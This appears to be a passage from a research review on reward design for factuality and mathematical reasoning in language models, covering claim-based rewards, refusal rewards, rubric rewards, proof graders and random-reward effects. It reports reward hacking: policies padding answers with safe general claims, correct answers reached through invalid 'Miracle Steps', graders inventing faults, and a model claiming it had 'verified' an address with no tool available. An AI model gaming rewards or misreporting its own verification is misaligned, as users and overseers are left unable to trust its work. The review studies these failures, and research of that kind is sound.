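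The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also rewards detail. An answer consisting of one correct claim scores 0.5 on the first term, while an answer consisting of nine correct claims scores 0.9. Very short answers are therefore a poor strategy even when $\lambda$ is zero.

The team first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most precise answers to 3,000 synthetic questions, with written reasoning before each answer. They then ran GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, with four answers per question. For comparison, they trained another copy with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within about 10% of each other in length.

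The table shows averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The team gave no figures for unsupported claims for the second and third rows.

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Imitation only | 55.9 | 17.5 | – | 51.0 |
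| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | – | 37.8 |
| GRPO: precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| GRPO: precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| GRPO: precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| GRPO: all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| GRPO: all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The team's main model is the version rewarded for precision and relevance. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the starting model's, it made 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. The paper presents a three-part reward, but this model used $\lambda = 0$, so it had no explicit reward for detail.

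The fifth row shows the effect of adding a small reward for detail to the reward for precision. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, and this model would have ranked best on those two measures alone, but its win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

In this table, training for precision alone increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, which does not support the team's warning that such training can lead to much shorter, less detailed answers. The 1 in the denominator may partly explain the increase. However, the answers became less relevant.

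The comparison with DPO also involves a difference in reward, because the DPO pairs reflected precision alone while the main GRPO model was rewarded for relevance as well. GRPO with precision alone is the closer match, and its win rate was 5.7 points above DPO's. Adding the relevance reward accounts for the other 10.9 points of the main model's lead, so most of the advantage in helpfulness came from that reward rather than the change of algorithm.

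In one published example, the starting model, when asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left both out, but it gave the hospital's address twice and explained that a location in Manhattan makes the hospital easily accessible. In its reasoning, it wrote that the address should be correct because "I've verified it before," though it had no search tool with which to verify anything.

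### Checking the reasoning against evidence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, checked the reasoning that comes before the answer. They first examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. They blame outcome rewards, which ignore those steps.

Li and Ng's theoretical argument for this is weaker than their examples. If a policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the variance of its update under a pass-or-fail reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is close to zero when $p$ is small, yet they conclude that the variance is then extremely high. The variance does grow relative to the square of the average update, and that ratio is $(1-p)/p$, or 99 when $p$ is 0.01. This explains why a policy learns slowly from questions it rarely gets right, but not why it would invent more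 facts.

Factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO) scores each sentence of the reasoning as 1 if the supplied Wikipedia text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is part of the reward. GRPO makes a true sentence in a poor answer less likely along with the rest of the answer, as the limewater example illustrated. FSPO corrects this by reversing the sign of the advantage for supported sentences in poor answers and for contradicted sentences in good ones. If an answer has an advantage of −0.5, for example, its supported sentences receive +0.5, while the contradicted and neutral ones keep −0.5.

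Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. We cannot attribute all of these gains to the step checks, because the policy also learned from outcome rewards on 10,000 problems. The proper comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same data. FSPO did better than GRPO on the two benchmarks compared, HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test.

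HaluEval-QA is also a strange measure of hallucination. The model reads two answers and picks the true one, so guessing should give about 50%. QwQ-32B scored 29.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 11.6%. Scores so far below chance suggest that some models failed to answer in the expected form. Li and Ng did not measure helpfulness or the number of correct facts in long answers.

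Two variants of DPO use factuality labels at different levels of detail. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses a single yes-or-no factuality label for each answer to correct pairs in which people preferred the less accurate answer.

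### Rewarding "I don't know"

A policy can also avoid a false answer by refusing to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that ordinary outcome rewards discourage this when they give refusals and wrong answers the same reward of 0, because only a guess then has a chance of earning more. In the paper's experiments, refusals quickly fell almost to zero under such a reward. The alternative is to give a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1.

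Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer earns -1. In a group with $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers, the average reward has the same sign as $c - w$, so a refusal scores above average only if wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The policy therefore learns to answer questions it would get right more than half the time and to refuse the rest.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combined a reward for refusals with checks on the reasoning. A correct final answer receives 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The policy also receives a reward equal to the share of claims in its reasoning that an external knowledge base supports, and another for correct formatting. Leaving aside the reward for supported claims, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the policy is right more than two thirds of the time.

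The paper tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 300 short factual questions from SimpleQA, before and after training. Wrong answers fell from 78.00% to 57.67%, which the paper presents as its main result, and refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. That leaves five correct answers each time. The model stopped guessing on about a fifth of the questions but did not become more knowledgeable. A refusal is usually better for a user than a false answer, so this is a gain, though a different one from that of Tian and colleagues, whose model stated more correct facts.

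The ablation by Ren and colleagues suggests that the improvement comes from the reward for refusals, although they attribute it to the supervision of the reasoning. All versions below include the formatting reward, and the figures are percentages.

| Further rewards | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, refused | ChineseSimpleQA, wrong | ChineseSimpleQA, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.00 | 24.00 | 74.33 | 20.00 |
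| Facts in the reasoning | 80.67 | 17.33 | 75.33 | 17.33 |
| Final answer | 60.67 | 37.33 | 41.00 | 55.00 |
| Both | 57.67 | 40.67 | 58.33 | 35.00 |
| Both, but a refusal costs 1 | 78.67 | 20.33 | 84.33 | 8.67 |

Rewarding supported facts in the reasoning, without rewarding the final answer, increased the number of wrong answers. Adding this reward to the final-answer reward reduced wrong answers by 3 points on SimpleQA, which is within the noise for 300 questions, and increased them by 17 points on the Chinese test. When the team penalized refusals, the benefit disappeared. A policy can fill its reasoning with true statements and still guess the final answer, much as a policy trained on VeriScore can surround its errors with safe claims.

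### Building the reward from what the model knows

If unfamiliar facts encourage a model to make things up, developers can reward it only for facts it already knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu take this approach in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A second model extracts the claims, and a third checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist for the question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small truthfulness model to score claims without looking anything up.

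During GRPO, the reward depends partly on an answer's recall and precision against the checklist. Suppose the list contains ten facts, and the answer states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is $6/10 = 0.6$, and its precision on the facts it mentions is $6/7 \approx 0.86$. The truthfulness model scores the rest of the answer, and smaller terms reward general quality and penalize length.

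The checklist approximates the missing denominator, which is everything important that the model can state correctly. A complete answer includes all of it. Counting all supported claims would reward facts about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes, but under the checklist they would earn no recall. They could still raise the average truthfulness score, so the checklist only partly closes the loophole.

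Li and colleagues report that rewards based on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall, while their method achieved the best balance of the two across four benchmarks. The candidate facts for their reward came from the model's internal knowledge, but they used Wikipedia to decide which of those facts counted as true. Their description of the reward as coming entirely from internal knowledge is therefore accurate only for the candidate facts. As with some rubrics, the reference was used before training began.

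### Correcting citations

When a model answers from supplied documents, each citation can be checked individually. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write an answer with citations, label each citation as correct, mismatched (the passage does not support the sentence) or irrelevant to the question, and then write a corrected answer. Two small outside models produced the labels for training, and GPT-4o wrote the first set of corrections. The team then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for accurate labels, the quality of both answers, and improvement from the first answer to the second.

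A correction earns the improvement reward as long as it is no worse than the first attempt, so copying that attempt would be enough. Only the quality thresholds give the policy an incentive to do more than copy.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 84.9 for citation quality after this training, compared with 55.6 when it was only prompted with examples and 81.5 for the best earlier training method. The share of expected short answers that appeared in its text rose much less, from 40.2% with prompting to 43.1%, so the main gain was in attribution. The citation score remains high when a citation matches its passage, even if the passage is wrong.

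### Which gains survive further tests

Human readers are the strongest check on a claim-based reward. Tian and colleagues hired crowdworkers to count the facts and errors in answers from Llama 1 before and after training with evidence-ranked pairs. The workers' estimate of accuracy in biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 26 points, compared with 25 points on FActScore. On medical questions, the gain was 18 points by the workers' count and 27 on FActScore. The improvement was real in both cases, but FActScore overstated the medical gain by half. Nearly all the research began with biographies, which may be unusually easy to score.

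Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human check, citing the cost. For the final evaluation, they ran VeriScore with different language models than they had used for the reward, and they used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the 8-billion-parameter starting model used in training. Changing the models guards against the quirks of a particular grader, but training and testing still shared any weakness in the scoring procedure, such as counting a trivial claim and an essential one equally.

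Deciding what counts as a claim is another source of error. An opening such as "Of course" needs no evidence, and a grader that looks for evidence anyway adds noise to the score. When Lin and colleagues tried to exclude such sentences, FActScore fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the model that chose which sentences to exclude made too many mistakes.

The studies differ more in the number of correct facts their models produced than in precision. That number rose with the evidence-ranked pairs of Tian and colleagues, the full *FLAME* method and the main model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. It fell slightly for Llama 2 with confidence-ranked pairs, and the gain in *KnowRL* came from refusals.

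The increase in supported claims that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported looks less solid when the benchmarks are considered separately. More than 40% of it came from Factory-Hard, a set of questions that people selected as difficult, where supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 and precision from 22.2% to 54.8%. Training without new information seems unlikely to have given the model so many more relevant facts about obscure subjects. GPT-4o also preferred the trained model's answers in only 47.1% of comparisons, the lowest rate on the six benchmarks. A drift toward safe, general statements would explain all three results. On LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about specific concepts and objects, supported claims hardly changed (36.8 to 37.2), precision rose by 19 points and the win rate was 65.2%. These results are better evidence that the model made fewer errors without becoming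 less useful.

Few of the other studies tested helpfulness on long answers. The all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues and *FLAME* both nearly preserved it. Two studies, one by Li and Ng and the other by Ren and colleagues, tested mathematics and science instead. Those tests could show whether a model reasoned less well, but not whether its answers became vaguer or more evasive.

Results on topics outside the training data are mixed. *FLAME* reduced errors on general factual questions as well as on biographies. On FAVA, a collection of varied requests for information, errors fell from 26.8 to 22.2 per answer, while correct facts rose from 28.1 to 29.0. But Amatya and colleagues found that the same method led a newer model to make fewer correct claims and did not improve its precision.

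Ren and colleagues applied Tian and colleagues' evidence-ranked DPO to two newer reasoning models. For one of them, Skywork-OR1-7B, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 76.33% to 43.33%, but refusals rose so much that correct answers fell from seven in 300 to one. On the Chinese questions, wrong answers increased slightly for that model and by almost 8 points for the other. The original method had increased the number of correct facts in biographies written by Llama 2, but with these models and short questions, it mostly changed how often the models answered.

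## Training experiments on mathematical reasoning

Outcome rewards are a stronger alternative to detailed criteria in mathematics than in factual writing, because they need only an answer key, with no rubric or grading model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the usual name for this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLVR took language models from poor to near-perfect results within a year on contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

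With criteria, a grader can still check whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound. It can also score proofs, which often have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues note that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. When such models check proofs, they also tend to accept ones with obvious flaws.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

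Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with outcome rewards and then examined how it reached its correct answers. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to draft a list of ways in which bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Four doctoral students checked the solutions and revised the list, which ended up with six types.

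| Type | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests three cases and declares the rule true for all | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | After confused or invalid steps, writes the correct result with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
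| Outcome irrelevance | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. The most common type is often a gap that one more line would fill, but canceling the 6s is an invalid method.

One problem in the study reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model trained on outcomes counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct, because one round sends $(x, y)$ to $(-x, 2-y)$ and two rounds return every point to its starting position. Checking only the final answer misses this error, just as it missed the canceling errors in RLRF's snow problem.

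Miracle Steps suggest that the model may sometimes have the answer before deriving it. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include it only 6.4% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those with other types of fault. The hand-checked sample had only 21 Miracle Steps solutions, so this difference is suggestive at best. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some answers during pretraining, but they acknowledge that the link to Miracle Steps is only a correlation.

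Four larger models, all from 2025, made the same kinds of mistake. The team tested them on 32 questions for which every correct answer from the small model rested on faulty reasoning. Annotators found faulty reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The team chose these questions because they invite such mistakes, so the rates are much higher than one would expect on ordinary problems.

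### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues then built a reward that penalizes such solutions. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems. The example in its prompt gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. Each rubric had to suit any valid method and avoid vague terms such as "rigor." The team dropped problems that Gemini answered incorrectly.

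Gemini also scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to reproduce those scores. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores and disagreed with 19. The small grader was less reliable, and 17.6% of the solutions to which it gave full marks were faulty. Its F1 score for detecting faulty solutions was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.38 for an existing step-level reward model and 0.55 for an untrained grader given a list of the six faults.

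For the main comparison, the team trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with PPO, changing only the reward, which came from the answer key for one copy and from the rubric scores for the other. Ordinary accuracy at $N$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ solutions has the correct answer. Verified accuracy also requires that Gemini find no fault in that solution. The results below are for AIME 2024 with $N = 1024$. Each ordinary accuracy is the sum of the verified accuracy and the gap that Mang and colleagues report.

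| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy (%) | 57.9 | 83.9 |
| Verified accuracy (%) | 26.7 | 62.6 |
| Gap (points) | 31.2 | 21.3 |

Verified accuracy rose by 35.9 points and ordinary accuracy by 26.0, which narrowed the gap between them by 9.9 points. Most of the improvement in verified accuracy came with correct answers to more problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The rise in verified accuracy is about three standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, but it comes from one training run per reward.

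The hand-labeled solutions show a smaller effect on soundness. Annotators judged 304 of 457 correct answers sound after rubric training (66.5%) and 251 of 403 after outcome training (62.3%). The difference of 4.2 points is a little over one standard error. This comparison probably understates the rubric's effect somewhat, because the rubric-trained model had correct answers on 139 problems and the outcome-trained model on only 121. The additional problems were probably harder, and correct answers to hard problems are more often faulty. Across both models, annotators found faults in 14% of the correct answers on MATH and 53% of those on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

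The hand labels show no sign that Gemini favored the rubric-trained model, even though Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training data and judged the final solutions. Gemini rejected about one sound solution in six from each model, and it accepted 1 of 153 faulty solutions from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the other. The size of $N$ is a more serious concern. Gemini accepted about 3% of faulty solutions overall, so if a problem has 100 faulty solutions with the correct answer, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 95%. Verified accuracy over 1,024 attempts could therefore be too high for both models.

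Mang and colleagues also report that rubric training cut Miracle Steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed. The counts leave out faulty solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, so the 71% applies only to faults that the rubric could detect. A policy that learned to write faulty solutions the rubric misses would look better by this count.

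The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of Gemini's knowledge, because the outcome-trained policy had only an answer key while the other policy learned from the judgments of a much stronger model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this but say that direct scoring by Gemini without rubrics would have cost too much, at about 200 calls per problem. That estimate is based on a separate call for every step of every solution. Gemini had already scored whole solutions against the rubrics to create the training data, and scoring them again without rubrics would have taken about the same number of calls. A small grader trained on those scores could then have served as the missing control.

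### Grading proofs without a reference solution

The Miracle Steps experiment used only problems with a known final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to train on proof problems without reference solutions, which open problems don't have. In the 2023 *Self-Refine* experiments, ChatGPT had failed at a related but simpler task, checking its own arithmetic.

DeepSeek replaced the missing references with expert judgments. The team collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap received 0. The team then trained a grader to read a problem and a proof, list the faults and give a score. If the experts' score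 is $s$ and the grader's is $\hat{s}$, the grader's reward is

$$1 - |\hat{s} - s|.$$

This reward favors a middle score when the grader is unsure. For example, if the chances of 0, 0.5 and 1 are 40%, 20% and 40%, a score of 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

A larger weakness is that the formula gives full reward to a grader that correctly scores a bad proof 0 but invents the faults that justify the score. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore had experts score some of the grader's analyses on whether the faults existed and justified the score, and trained a second model to do the same. The grader's reward became its accuracy multiplied by the second model's score, so an accurate score with invented faults no longer earned full reward.

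The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the second model measured that quality, and training had rewarded the grader for getting high ratings from it. Some of the rise could reflect features that this model rates highly, whether or not they make an analysis better. Expert scores for the new analyses would have been stronger evidence.

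### A reward for admitting a flawed proof

The team next trained the policy, the model that writes the proofs. Early versions could often correct a fault when the grader pointed it out. When they had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, however, they tended to call it correct even if the grader could easily find errors. The reward was designed to change this. After each proof, the policy writes its own analysis and gives itself a score $s'$. If $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof and $m$ is the second-level score for the policy's analysis, then a response in the required format earns

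$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m.$$

Here are some of the possible cases.

| Proof, by the grader's score | Policy's own score | Analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed (0) | 1 | any | 0 |
| Flawed (0) | 0 | sound ($m=1$) | 0.24 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | unsound ($m=0$) | 0.38 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | sound ($m=1$) | 0.62 |
| Correct (1) | 0 | any | 0.76 |
| Correct (1) | 1 | sound ($m=1$) | 1 |

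A flawed proof earns 0.24 if the policy identifies what is wrong with it and nothing if the policy calls it correct. The policy has no incentive to write a flawed proof on purpose, because a correct proof earns 0.76 even if the policy calls it flawed. Suppose that a proof is correct with probability $p$ and otherwise fatally flawed, and that the analysis is sound whenever the score is right. Calling the proof correct then earns $p$ on average, and calling it flawed earns $0.76p + 0.24(1-p)$, so the policy should call it correct only when $p$ is above 50%.

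Unlike an outcome reward, this reward also provides a training signal when every proof in a group fails. Suppose the policy recognizes a quarter of its failures, so that those responses earn 0.24 and the others 0. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the advantages are as large as if a quarter of the proofs had been correct under an outcome reward. Problems far beyond the policy's ability therefore still train it to recognize failure, although this does not directly teach it how to prove anything.

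As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, which made new proofs harder to label for the grader. The team automated the labeling with a procedure that generated many analyses of each proof. When an analysis reported a fault, the procedure ran several second-level checks and used their votes to decide whether the fault was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, that score became the label. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof was labeled correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

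Repeated checking works well for errors that a grader occasionally catches. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. But analyses by the same model are not fully independent. If the model lacks the knowledge needed to recognize an invalid step, all 64 may miss the error, and the false label then becomes training data.

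### Who graded the results

Mathematicians assessed the main contest results. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The IMO result is probably the least vulnerable to leaked solutions, because the other two contests took place about a year before the paper appeared.

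These scores required a great deal of computation. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, one at a time, and wrote a new proof from each pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. If each new proof also received 64 analyses, a problem that took all 16 rounds would require more than half a million analyses. The experts saw only the proof with the highest score. The contest results therefore depend on the grader both in training and in the search for a proof.

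DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. The model did better than Google DeepMind's DeepThink system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half. DeepThink's scores came from an earlier publication, so different people graded the two systems.

DeepSeek's own grader also scored the model in two other tests. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, the model scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without revising its proofs. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, its scores rose as it revised its proofs over up to eight attempts. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is biased in DeepSeek's favor because only DeepSeek's model was trained to score well with this grader.

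In both tests, a majority vote of several analyses decided whether a proof counted as correct. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority votes hardly help a grader detect errors, because the vote misses any error that most of the analyses miss. They instead reject a proof as soon as any check finds an error. In their best version, the grader reads the whole proof, then each half, then smaller parts.

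They tested this method on 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions. With a single reading, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs but caught only about 66% of the flawed ones (calculated from the paper's combined score). With up to seven checks, it accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and caught 81.6% of the flawed ones.

Some of the apparent loss on correct proofs came from mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and human graders had accepted. Nine contained a critical error the graders had missed, nine contained a minor error, and two had been rejected without grounds. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker grader, 18 of 20 rejections were groundless. Strict checking therefore suits strong graders better than weak ones. Expert scores like those used to train DeepSeek's grader can also be wrong.

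DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that a model can learn from graded proofs without reference solutions. It is weaker evidence about the individual parts of the method, because the contest results come only from the complete system. No comparison run tested how well the policy would have done without the second-level check or the reward for self-assessment.

### Gains from random rewards

An improvement in mathematics may have little to do with the information in the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a series of increasingly uninformative rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

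| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from the spurious rewards or got worse. It also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

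Rewards assigned by coin toss push each answer up as often as down. To explain how a model can still learn from them, Shao, Li and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, the range for a token that starts at 50% is 40% to 60%. Above 60%, rewards can no longer push the probability up but can still push it down, and the reverse happens below 40%.

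Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, calculate how clipping affects a token that starts with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 68% applies. Clipping therefore limits random decreases in the token's probability but not random increases, and on average the token becomes more likely. In this way, random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao, Li and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

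For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to write Python code in its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Every spurious reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models.

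*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its own starting version when that version is given a good prompt. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B would disappear in that comparison.

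### Leaked test problems

Memorized test problems are another possible source of the gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. It also completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME contest but none from the 2025 contest.

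The team then generated new arithmetic problems with long chains of fractions, squares and cubes. A pass-or-fail reward almost never paid out, because the answers had many decimal places, so they used a graded one. For a model's answer $a$ and correct answer $b$, it was

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, then 8,586.4 earns about 0.80 and 9,000 earns about 0.48. This is a finer outcome reward, with no judgment of the reasoning, and it was enough to make learning possible where a pass-or-fail reward was not.

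Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with the correct version of this reward, and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by its starting version. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that random rewards succeed on MATH-500 because of leakage rather than mathematical ability.

That conclusion may be too strong. The new problems differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as in age, and the model may have had no dormant strategy for long decimal arithmetic. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo 2 model on prompts of random tokens. The result depended sharply on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, although they contained no problem. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests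 that random rewards can make an existing ability easier to use.

The role of clipping is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers clipping, leakage and the strength of the starting model as explanations. It describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

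### What this means for older gains on GSM8K and MATH

Researchers can test a new reward without settling that dispute. They can train the same model for the same time on a random reward, give the starting model a good prompt, repeat the experiment with another model family, and use problems newer than all the models. A gain that survives these checks probably comes from the information in the reward.

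The random-reward result mainly casts doubt on experiments on Qwen2.5 that measure improvement over the starting model. This doubt partly applies to Li and Ng's factuality method, because they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. Their comparison with ordinary GRPO somewhat reduces it, since any benefit that does not depend on the reward should appear in both runs.

This problem is less of a concern for RLRF, which used Llama 2. Its baseline also happened to serve as a control, because the baseline's reward model could not recognize correct solutions and so gave close to random rewards for mathematics. The baseline did not improve on GSM8K, so the full method's gain probably did come from information in the feedback.

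Leakage of test problems into training data can inflate the starting score as well as the gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not test GSM8K for leakage, but its problems have been public since 2021, so a model trained on later web text may have seen them. Comparisons between two policies that share a starting model are more trustworthy than either policy's absolute score, but they can still mislead if one reward encourages recall more than the other.

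This exception matters for the Miracle Steps experiment. AIME 2024 was public before Qwen3 came out, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues found signs of memorization in Qwen3 similar to those in Qwen2.5. Verified accuracy excludes a remembered answer without an argument, but it would count a remembered full solution. When Qwen2.5 completed truncated problems, it often wrote coherent reasoning as well as the answer. Such a solution would earn full marks under a rubric, so some of the rubric-trained model's lead on AIME 2024 could reflect better recall of published solutions. A test on AIME 2025 would be more informative.

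### Proof graders in 2026

Much of the work has moved to proofs now that final-answer contests are close to saturation. Huang and colleagues describe automatic checking as central to almost all systems that solve hard problems through repeated attempts, including several that claimed gold-medal scores at the IMO. DeepSeek got its results using graders that read ordinary mathematical prose, and people confirmed the final proofs. A formal proof checker such as Lean can replace the grader's judgment of each step with a mechanical test, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Huang and colleagues report that AI systems in research mathematics still relied heavily on human experts to verify their work, mainly because the systems could not check it reliably themselves.

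## Theory and experiments on models that grade themselves

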